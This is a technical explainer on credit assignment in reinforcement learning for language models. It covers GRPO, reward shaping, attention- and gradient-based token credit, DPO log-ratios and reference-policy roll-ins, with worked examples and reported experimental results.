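GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* the same month, also drops the value network, partly because that network is usually about as large as the language model. For each question it samples $G$ responses and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

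$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

If one of four responses is correct, GRPO gives its tokens an advantage of 1.73 and the tokens of the other three $-0.58$. RLOO would give them 1 and $-0.33$. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. The division gives more weight to questions where nearly all the responses are correct or nearly all are wrong. A correct response has an advantage of 1 if half of 64 attempts succeed, but 7.9 if it is the only success. If all the responses have the same score, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

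GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty out of the reward, so every token in a response has the same advantage. Some researchers argue that GRPO nevertheless contains an implicit process reward. The original version averages the update over the tokens in each response, so a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token one. In the policy gradient derived above, the two tokens would count equally.

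GRPO, using 64 responses per question, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. In tests on a smaller model, GRPO beat a method that trained only on the model's own correct responses. GRPO did better still with a separate reward for each step, so the paper that introduced it already contained evidence for finer credit. Those tests didn't include PPO, so they can't show whether PPO's value network would have helped.

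According to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), GRPO had nonetheless become popular by October 2025 because of its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1. That paper uses DAPO, a variant that weights all tokens in a group equally and skips questions where every response is right or every response is wrong. *AgentMath* (2025) uses one advantage for a whole solution, including its calls to external tools, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) builds on the same formula for a similar task. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a system that uses GRPO to train models to repair software.

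*Reasoning Curriculum*, *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omit the KL penalty from their training objectives, which removes the last part of the original RLHF reward that varied from token to token.

Outcome-only GRPO was still a standard baseline in October 2026. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a variant that raised first-attempt accuracy by 6.0 percentage points across five maths benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6), with almost no extra training time. Zhang found 56 methods for credit assignment in language models published between January 2024 and July 2026. These sources show that sequence-level advantages are common and that many researchers want to improve on them, but not what share of all training uses them.

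### Should annotators mark the parts?

In a 2020 forum discussion of Stiennon and colleagues' work, one participant questioned whether labellers should compare whole summaries. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", the reader objects to "Canada". The participant thought it needlessly indirect to turn this objection into a preference between two summaries and then use reinforcement learning to recover it. They proposed that annotators mark good and bad tokens, and that training directly raise the probability of the good ones and lower that of the bad ones.

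Another participant asked whether this was the same method with a horizon of one token, so that each token would be credited only with its immediate reward. The first replied that shortening the horizon alone would be useless, because the last token would get all the credit for the final score. The method would also need rewards along the way, which the annotators' marks would supply.

Marking wrong tokens works best when an error is confined to a few words. A summary that omits the main point has no wrong token to mark. An earlier choice can also lead to later errors. If a summary invents two sisters and then describes them, the first mention makes the later false sentences likely. Marking those later sentences would show where the errors appeared but not which choice led to them.

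In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea but kept reward models and PPO. Their annotators marked errors in answers to factual questions. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentences or clauses contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one reward model to detect irrelevant or repetitive clauses and another to detect false sentences. A third scored the completeness of the whole answer. PPO received each score at the end of the clause, sentence or answer it applied to, in addition to the usual KL penalty.

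Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers. The reward model for factual errors detected none in 81.6% of sentences from the model trained on these marks, compared with 78.1% after ordinary RLHF. On 200 questions, human judges preferred the new model's answer 61 times and the ordinary RLHF model's 49 times, with the rest tied. That difference could easily be due to chance.

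The experiment changed the type of feedback as well as its location, so it can't isolate the value of local rewards. Completeness improved too, although its reward still came at the end of the answer. The ordinary reward model was also weak, correctly predicting which answer people preferred only 57.2% of the time. Separate scores also require someone to decide how much each kind of error matters, a trade-off the labeller makes when comparing whole answers. When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 to 110 tokens.

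Wu and colleagues' other experiment, on reducing toxic language, is a cleaner test because both versions used the same toxicity detector. One version scored only the complete text, while the other scored the text after every sentence and rewarded each sentence by how much it reduced toxicity. The sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant that the response can't affect. On the detector's scale from 0 to 1, the most toxic of four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one final score, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text than the single score did, by an automatic measure.

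Schulman and colleagues' analysis implies that dividing the reward in this way doesn't change any token's exact advantage, so the sentence rewards probably helped by making those advantages easier to estimate. But the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the method requires a measure that can score unfinished text, as do Bahdanau and colleagues' rewards for translation.

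## Can one score be divided among the tokens of a response?

In the experiment on toxic language, each sentence earned the amount by which it reduced a detector's score. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had analysed rewards of this kind in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. Their technique, potential-based reward shaping, gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

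$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Suppose the only original reward is the final score $R$, and a finished response has a potential of zero. The new rewards for a response to prompt $x$ then add up to $R - \Phi(x)$, because the potentials in between cancel. Since $\Phi(x)$ is the same for every response to that prompt, subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best.

In the maths problem with two first steps, suppose the learner takes A and then fails. We can use its chance of success as the potential, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.4 after A. Step A gets $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, and the rest of the solution gets $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$. The total is $-0.5$, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting potential of 0.5.

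These credits equal the true advantages because the potential is the learner's true value. If the potential after A were 0.9, the credits would be $+0.4$ and $-0.9$. They would still add up to $-0.5$, and the best policy would not change.

For text, the shaping theorem covers any division in which each token's share depends only on the prefix and the token, and the shares add up to $R$ minus a constant for the prompt. Each prefix has only one history, so we can define its potential as that constant plus the sum of the shares so far, which makes the division a case of shaping. The theorem therefore guarantees that such a division leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not that each share reflects how much its token contributed to the score.

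The effect on training depends on the algorithm:

- REINFORCE can weight each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. This sum is $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. In the failed attempt, A's weight is still $-0.1 - 0.4 = -0.5$. Giving A only its own $-0.1$ would be like setting $\lambda = 0$ in PPO.
- PPO has a value network, which would now have to predict $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. If its predictions were exact, each $\delta_t$ would be the same with or without shaping. Shaping helps if the difference is easier to learn than the value itself.
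- RLOO and GRPO weight every token by the response's total reward relative to other responses. The constant $\Phi(x)$ cancels in that comparison, so shaping has no effect.

### Attention weights

A transformer reward model computes its score from the last token's internal representation, which combines information from all the tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to divide the score $R$ among the tokens. Its method, attention-based credit (ABC), takes the weights from the reward model's last layer, averages them over the attention heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. A token with weight $\alpha_i$ gets $\alpha_i R$, so the shares add up to $R$. ABC needs almost no extra computation because the reward model already calculates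 the weights.

They compared it with ordinary RLHF, which pays the whole score at the end, and with equal shares for all tokens. All three used PPO with the same settings. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task and model | Paid at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
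| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention weights clearly helped with film reviews. In dialogue, dividing the score equally among tokens achieved 86% of the gain without any information about which tokens mattered. An automatic judge preferred the ABC model's dialogue responses to those of the ordinary RLHF model 69.3% of the time, but that comparison did not include a model trained with equal shares.

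Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the final score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the failed attempt through B, the correct credits are $+0.1$ for B and $-0.6$ for the rest, which no set of attention weights can produce.

The proof that ABC preserves the best policy also has a problem. Its potential is the final score multiplied by the attention paid to the tokens so far. A potential must depend only on the prefix, but the final score also depends on what the model writes next. The proof avoids this by assuming that the model always continues a given prefix in the same way, whereas RLHF samples its responses.

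The shares still add up to $R$, so a policy's expected total reward doesn't change. But PPO credits a token only with the rewards that follow it. Suppose the reward model puts 90% of its attention on the first step of the maths problem and 10% on the second. After A, the learner succeeds 40% of the time, so a correct second step has an advantage of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ when the reward isn't divided. With the division, only a tenth of the reward remains, and the advantage shrinks to $0.1 - 0.04 = 0.06$. The KL penalty doesn't shrink with it, so training holds later tokens closer to the frozen starting model.

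*SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance and proposes Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution to the score over all possible orders of adding the segments. It can be negative, and the segments' values add up to the total score.

### Scores for unfinished responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model's scoring layer at every token instead of only the last. Each token's reward is the change in score:

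$$\tilde r_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

This is potential-based shaping with the prefix score as the potential. The rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt, and a token's share can be positive or negative whatever the final score is. One pass through the reward model gives all the prefix scores, with no further training.

However, the reward model was trained to score complete responses, not to predict from a prefix how the finished response will score. Suppose it gives the prompt a score of 0, a half-finished proof $-2$ because the conclusion is missing, and the finished proof 1. The first half then gets $-2$ and the second half $+3$, even if both are equally good. Training can correct such errors in a PPO value network that starts from the reward model, but RED's prefix scores stay fixed.

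Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO on question answering and summarisation. "Margin" in the table is the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of the model before reinforcement learning, minus the percentage it thought worse:

| Task and model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | Margin, PPO | Margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
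| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

The reward rose in all six cases, but the margin as judged by GPT-4 rose substantially in only three. With LLaMA 3 on questions, the reward rose by 1.66 but the margin barely changed. RED can therefore raise a model's reward without improving its responses according to another judge.

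ABC did worse than ordinary PPO in these experiments, with a reward of $-0.428$ for LLaMA on questions. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't fully capture what determines the score. They also report that RED raised RLOO's reward on the same task from $-0.079$ to 0.253. If RLOO weights tokens by total reward, shaping can't affect it, so either their version weights tokens differently or the gain is noise.

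### Reward gradients

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the reward model to estimate what would happen if a token became more likely. Their method, DATC, adjusts GRPO's shared advantage $A$ as follows:

1. Score the response and compute the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the reward model.
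2. Use the gradient to estimate how the score would change if each other token in the vocabulary stood in that position.
3. Combine these estimates with the learner's probabilities into a number $d_t$, which is positive if making the chosen token more likely should raise the score.
4. Give the token the advantage $A\,w_t$, where
$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{A d_k/\tau}}.$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights can be. The weights average 1, so the advantages add up to the same total as in GRPO. In a two-token response with $d = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 1.46 and 0.54 if $A = 1$. If $A = -1$, they swap, so the second token gets most of the penalty. The two tokens' advantages still have the same sign, as with attention weights.

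Preserving this total doesn't preserve the best policy, because DATC multiplies the updates by weights that depend on the outcome. Suppose $A$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability whichever first token the learner writes. GRPO's updates for the first token in the example would average to zero. DATC's weights would give that token an average advantage of $(1.46 - 0.54)/2 = +0.46$, so training would make it more likely because of the gradient alone. Hu and colleagues prove that their weights raise the predicted reward, but only for a small step, in a simplified model where each position's probabilities can change independently.

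The experiments used a lightly fine-tuned base model and an instruction-tuned model from each of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, DATC raised the win rate from 37.4% to 49.6% for the base Qwen model and from 72.8% to 73.7% for the instruction-tuned one, though the second gain is smaller than the standard deviation across three training runs. The win rate rose from 9.7% to 12.6% for the base Llama model and from 21.6% to 27.1% for the instruction-tuned one. DATC increased the GPU time for training by 5.7% to 9.1%.

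To test whether the positions of the weights mattered, Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response in a control experiment on the Qwen base model. The win rate fell to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, so the gain depended on giving the right tokens the larger weights, not just on having unequal weights. When they used the size of the gradients but ignored their direction, the win rate fell to 1.5%, which shows that bad weights can ruin training even when they average 1.

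RED reached 13.2% in the same set-up, compared with GRPO's 37.4%, although it had produced consistent gains in Li and colleagues' experiments. Poor prefix scores could explain why the two studies differ, and so could the switch from PPO to GRPO, which has no value network to correct for poor scores.

The information behind a check may also help divide its score among tokens. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, train with several checks on each response. For each check, they process the response again with and without the information behind it, such as a database error message, and give more of that check's advantage to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most. This raised average accuracy across six tests of writing database queries from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

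### Log-probability ratios

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It uses

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

as the score of response $y$, where $\pi_0$ is the frozen starting model, and fits these scores to people's choices with the formula used for RLHF reward models. Like the KL penalty, this score is a sum of one term per token, so it comes already divided.

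Rafailov and colleagues worked out what the terms mean. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL penalty, then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are its values, with the penalty taken into account. Because appending a token has a known result,

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \beta\log\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

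$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is a shaped reward with $V^*$ as the potential. Each token's log-ratio is therefore its advantage under the best policy, and the log-ratios add up to $R - V^*(x)$. A language model's logits, the numbers from which it computes token probabilities, are Q-values up to a constant at each prefix, which is what "secretly a Q-function" means in the paper's title.

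These advantages can differ greatly from the learner's own. When the only reward comes at the end, $V^*(s)$ is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{R/\beta}\mid s]$. If the learner in the maths problem is the starting model and $\beta = 0.1$, $V^*$ is 0.931 at the start, 0.908 after A and 0.949 after B. A gets about $-0.02$ and B about $+0.02$, compared with $-0.1$ and $+0.1$ under the learner. If the solution fails after B, the later tokens get $-0.95$ instead of $-0.6$. The best policy almost always finishes correctly from either step, so its success hardly depends on the first step. Setlur and colleagues raised the same objection to roll-outs by a very strong policy.

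### Many divisions fit the same preferences

People compare complete responses, so their choices depend only on total scores. A two-token response with a total score of 1 could have token rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and $-4$. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by the change in some potential, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy.

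DPO selects one division from each such class because a model's probabilities must add up to 1 at every prefix. But no amount of preference data could show that this division is a better guide to the learner's mistakes than another member of the class.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example as evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from an entry-level to a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model marked both errors and changed little for the other tokens. The researchers call for a larger study, since a few examples can't show how often this works.

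They also tested the Q-function interpretation by searching for responses with high probability under the DPO model. If log-ratios are advantages, this should work like a search guided by a value function. Keeping the five best partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five lowered the win rate again and made the summaries much longer. The result is consistent with the interpretation but doesn't confirm it, because many language models benefit from a modest beam search.

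Reinforced token optimisation, which Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DPO Meets PPO*, uses log-ratios for further training. It first trains a model with DPO, then uses that model's log-ratios as token rewards for PPO. If the log-ratios were the only reward and the KL penalty had the same strength $\beta$, the expected total would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right],$$

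which is highest when $\pi_\theta$ equals the DPO model. Perfect optimisation would reproduce the model that supplied the rewards. Any improvement over it must come from a weaker penalty, an additional reward, or the way training generalises from the learner's own responses. (PRIME, a method for reasoning tasks, also uses log-ratios as rewards but trains them on whether final answers are correct.)

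### Rewards from demonstrations

Demonstrations, such as example answers, have no score to divide. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make the demonstrator's choices optimal. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) showed that one form of it amounts to ordinary maximum likelihood training plus a penalty on the squares of the model's implied token rewards. In the paper's experiments, this form performed at least as well on tasks as maximum likelihood alone and produced more varied text.

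Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations also learns a reward. By the same algebra as for DPO, the log-probability that the fine-tuned model gives a token equals a reward plus a change in value. But log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short responses. The method therefore subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

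$$\hat r_t = \log\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

A token gets a positive reward if it became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning. The rewards add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, but there is no independent score for this total to match. On-policy distillation uses a teacher's log-probabilities in a similar way.

*Beyond Imitation* trains the fine-tuned model further with REINFORCE on the same 100,000 prompts. Its experiments include an unusually clean test of dividing a reward. One version weights each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, while the other gives the total of all the token rewards at the end. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each version to the fine-tuned model, counting each tie as half a win. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests.

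| Model | AlpacaEval, paid at end | AlpacaEval, paid per token | Arena-Hard, paid at end | Arena-Hard, paid per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.9 | 57.3 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 65.6 | 66.7 | 58.0 | 58.9 |

Both versions have the same objective. A token can't affect the rewards of earlier tokens, so leaving those rewards out of its weight reduces noise without changing the average update. The benefit was between 0.6 and 2.7 points for three of the models. It was much larger for Mistral, where giving the reward at the end left the model slightly worse than before.

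The halfway checkpoint mattered more than the division in most cases. Without it, LLaMA's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 60.6% to 49.8%, about even with the fine-tuned model. The paper also proves that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in inferred reward minus $2H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any token's reward. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the amount subtracted is 10, so the guarantee is weak for long responses.

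### Why do the trained models improve if the best policy is the same?

Chan and colleagues did not expect ABC to improve final performance much, since it was supposed to leave the best policy unchanged. But training seldom reaches the best policy, so a method that learns faster will look better after a fixed number of steps. On film reviews, ABC matched ordinary RLHF's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps.

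Stability also explains some of the gains. When Chan and colleagues raised the length of the reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, runs with a single final reward failed more often, while those that succeeded did about as well as before. Splitting the reward equally among tokens was as stable as splitting it by attention weights. One likely reason for the failures is that a final reward has little direct effect on early tokens in PPO when $\lambda$ is below 1. Spreading the reward out puts some of it closer to those tokens. Raising $\lambda$ might have the same effect, and Chan and colleagues say they did not search extensively for better settings.

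Li and colleagues' noise test also suggests that the division needn't be very accurate. They added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between a response's token rewards, RED still beat a single final reward. But random noise averages out over many responses. The test doesn't cover consistent errors, such as a reward model's tendency to undervalue unfinished proofs, which wouldn't average out.

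## What happens when reference-policy roll-ins and roll-outs are used in RLHF?

Attention weights, prefix scores and log-ratios all divide the score of a response that the learner wrote alone. SEARN, AggreVaTe and LOLS let a reference policy write part of the output, either the prefix or the completion. Jonathan Chang and colleagues brought this approach to RLHF in 2023 with a family of algorithms, RL with guided feedback (RLGF). Their reference policy, the "guide", is usually a supervised model that generates text by nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the most probable candidates.

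All the algorithms follow the same procedure:

1. The roll-in policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. The algorithm cuts the response at a random position and keeps the prefix.
3. The roll-out policy completes the response from there.
4. A reward function scores the finished text.
5. A value network learns to predict these scores, and PPO's clipped update changes the learner.

### Four ways to share the work

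In ordinary PPO, the learner does both the roll-in and the roll-out.

In PPO++, the guide policy writes the prefix (the roll-in) with probability $\beta$, and the learner writes it otherwise. The learner always completes the response, so the advantages measure how each token changes the learner's expected reward. However, some of these advantages are computed at prefixes that the learner would rarely write.

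AggreVaTeD reverses the roles. The learner writes most of the prefixes and the guide completes them, so a token's advantage measures how much it helps if the guide takes over. This is Sun and colleagues' algorithm of 2017 with PPO's update in place of the original one. (The paper is inconsistent about the learner's share of the roll-ins. The algorithm listing makes it 80%, but the discussion of the results treats 80% as the guide's share.)

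D²LOLS runs AggreVaTeD for a fixed part of training and then switches to PPO++.

In the maths problem with two possible first steps, the learner succeeds 40% of the time after A and 60% after B, while the guide succeeds 100% of the time after A and 80% after B. PPO trains the learner to choose B more often, so it gets less and less practice at continuing from A. AggreVaTeD trains it to choose A, whether or not it can finish from there. PPO++ bases the first choice on the learner's own success rates but keeps supplying prefixes that contain A. If practice raises the learner's success rate after A from 40% to 90%, A becomes the better choice for the learner, and its responses from the prompt alone will shift towards A.

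### Why D²LOLS switches instead of mixing

LOLS combines guide and learner roll-outs throughout training. In the RLGF version, each update uses a weighted average of the learner's and the guide's advantages, $\alpha A^{\pi} + (1-\alpha)A^{g}$.

The guide's and learner's advantages can cancel. In the maths problem, the guide always takes A, so its advantages are 0 for A and $-0.2$ for B. The learner's are $-0.1$ for A and $+0.1$ for B. With equal weights, both steps get $-0.05$, so the update favours neither. This is the gap that weakens LOLS's guarantee.

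D²LOLS uses the guide's values for updates in the first phase and the learner's values in the second, and never adds the two advantages together. In the maths problem, the learner first moves to A. It then practises finishing the problem by itself, and goes back to B only if it can't raise its success rate after A above 60%.

However, someone has to choose when to switch. In a test on film reviews, switching after 20% of training gave a score of 0.896 out of 1, compared with 0.886 after 50% and 0.803 after 80%.

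### What the guarantees assume

AggreVaTeD's guarantee compares the learner with the guide. If the updates are no-regret, at least one policy $\pi_t$ found during training satisfies

$$V^{\pi_t} \ge V^{g} + H\,\epsilon_{\text{class}},$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens. $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the best average advantage that any policy the network can represent would achieve at the learner's prefixes, with the guide completing the response. If the network can represent the guide, $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ can't be negative, because copying the guide has an advantage of zero. An average advantage of 0.001 per token would put the learner 0.05 ahead of the guide over 50 tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover PPO updates to a neural network, which may not be no-regret, and it doesn't compare the learner with the best possible policy.

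PPO++ has a guarantee of that second kind, which Chang and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford's work on conservative policy iteration. Suppose the guide does half of the roll-ins, and training has reached a point where changing any single choice would gain at most $\epsilon$ on average. Then

$$V^{\pi} \ge V^{\pi^*} - O\!\left(H^2\,\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{g}(s)}\;\epsilon\right),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ visits prefix $s$. The ratio is small only if the guide often writes the prefixes that the best policy would write. This requirement is called the coverage condition. The guide doesn't have to complete those prefixes well, because the learner does that.

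The ratio grows quickly with response length. Suppose the best policy always writes the same response, and the guide gives each of its tokens a probability of 90%. After 50 tokens the ratio is about 194, and with $H^2 = 2{,}500$ the bound multiplies $\epsilon$ by about 485,000. After 500 tokens the ratio is about $10^{23}$. Nucleus sampling gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, so if the best policy uses one of them, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The theory is therefore a reason to try a guide's prefixes, but we can't use it to predict whether they will help in a long response.

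### Results for RLGF

Chang and colleagues tested the algorithms on three tasks. The first was to continue a film review so that a classifier would rate it as positive, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, CommonGen, the model writes a sentence that contains three to five given words, and a measure called SPIDER compares it with human sentences. The third was summarising Reddit posts, known as TL;DR. The learner in this table always starts from a supervised model:

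| Method | Roll-in | Roll-out | Film reviews | CommonGen | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learner | Learner | 0.767 | 1.974 | 54.25% |
| PPO++ | Guide or learner | Learner | 0.883 | 2.004 | 55.01% |
| AggreVaTeD | Mostly learner | Guide | 0.852 | 1.971 | 48.98% |
| LOLS | Both of the above | Both of the above | 0.898 | 1.980 | – |
| D²LOLS | AggreVaTeD, then PPO++ | AggreVaTeD, then PPO++ | 0.903 | 2.020 | – |

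The scores for reviews and CommonGen come from an earlier version of the paper, which averaged five training runs for reviews and used only one for CommonGen.

The review results are the strongest evidence. PPO++ beat PPO by 0.116, while the standard deviations between runs were about 0.02 or less. The guide scored only 0.552, far below PPO, so a reference policy can supply useful prefixes without being good at the task. Replacing it with GPT-3, which scored 0.77 by itself, didn't help further. GPT-2 trained with PPO++ then reached 0.867 in a single run, compared with an average of 0.887 from the same starting model with the weaker guide. With the weaker guide, raising its share of the roll-ins from 20% to 80% lowered the average from 0.887 to 0.821.

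D²LOLS scored 0.005 higher than LOLS on reviews, well within the variation between runs, so its theoretical advantage over mixing had no clear effect there. On CommonGen it scored 0.040 higher, but one run of each isn't enough to establish a difference of that size.

The TL;DR results are even weaker evidence. Each method had a single training run, and a language model, Llama2-13B-chat, compared each summary with a human-written one. PPO++ led PPO by 0.76 percentage points, but with 6,550 test posts, the choice of posts alone gives such a difference a standard error of about 0.9 points. Results also vary between training runs. In a later TL;DR experiment with another model and another judge, the standard deviation between PPO runs was 2.5 points. If these runs varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and even AggreVaTeD's deficit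 of 5.3 points would be only about 1.5 times that. Chang and colleagues did not test D²LOLS on this task.

### Restarting from human summaries

That later experiment is in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). Its algorithm, DR-PO, cuts a response from an existing dataset at a random position and lets the learner complete it, so it doesn't need a guide to write prefixes during training. PPO then updates the learner on the completion. If the dataset consists of responses from the supervised model, this is nearly the same as PPO++ with the guide generating every roll-in, but it takes less compute.

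The paper proposes DR-PO as a way to reuse the preference data used to train the reward model. But in the TL;DR experiments, the prefixes came from a separate set of human-written summaries, so the roll-in policy was in effect a human writer.

GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to human-written ones in 70.2% of comparisons, against 62.3% for PPO's. Both figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.5 points. DR-PO also scored higher on the reward model (1.52 against 1.17) and drifted about as far from the supervised model as PPO did. This is much better evidence for reference roll-ins than the TL;DR result for PPO++.

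In a single-run test, the win rate was 60.7% with no human prefixes, 66.5% when half the responses started from one, and 68.5% when all of them did. With the film reviews, by contrast, using a large share of guide prefixes hurt. The reason may be that human prefixes are better than a weak guide's, but neither paper compares the two.

DR-PO's guarantee also depends on coverage, and in two ways. It promises performance close to that of any policy whose responses the data cover. The error in the estimated values contributes

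$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon_{\text{eval}}$$

to the bound, where $\epsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the size of that error and $C$ is the largest ratio between the other policy's probability of reaching a prefix and choosing a token there and the supervised model's. In the 50-token example, $\sqrt{C}$ is about 14. The other requirement concerns the reward model, which learns from comparisons of complete responses and may misjudge responses unlike any that people compared. Good prefixes don't fix this problem, so DR-PO keeps the KL penalty. The guarantee for PPO++ avoids the issue by assuming that the true reward is known.

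### Starting from partial solutions

A reward model can nearly always rank a summariser's output above or below other summaries. But on a hard maths problem, every attempt may fail and receive the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from, however the score is divided among tokens.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that the chance of finding a correct solution by luck falls exponentially with its length. If a solution requires 20 choices between two options and only one sequence is right, a learner that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a prefix supplies the first 19 choices, the learner succeeds half the time and soon learns the last one. Shortening the prefix to 18 choices then leaves one new choice to learn, and so on back to the beginning. Ranzato and colleagues' MIXER used the same backwards schedule for translation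 in 2015.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reuse your FLOPs* that this difference can be as large as the example suggests. On some problems, standard reinforcement learning needs a number of samples exponential in the response's length, while their method, PrefixRL, needs only a polynomial number.

The main experiments used 1,000 problems that a Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. The model was sampled further until it found one correct solution to each problem, and each solution was cut at three random points between 40% and 80% of the way through. The roll-in is one of the resulting prefixes, and the learner generates the roll-out. Training also includes the original problems without a prefix. The update excludes the prefix tokens, so training doesn't directly push the learner to imitate them.

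Correct solutions help with coverage, because a policy that reproduces a solution visits all its prefixes. Setlur and colleagues assume that the network can represent such a policy, and in their bound the number of updates needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts it took to find a correct solution. A problem that took a million attempts to solve would need about twice as many updates as one that took a thousand.

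With equal computation, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original problems was more than 45 percentage points above that of the strongest alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the same correct solutions before standard reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same accuracy with about half the computation, even counting the search for correct solutions. On AIME 2025, which was not part of training, first-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Prefixes from a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

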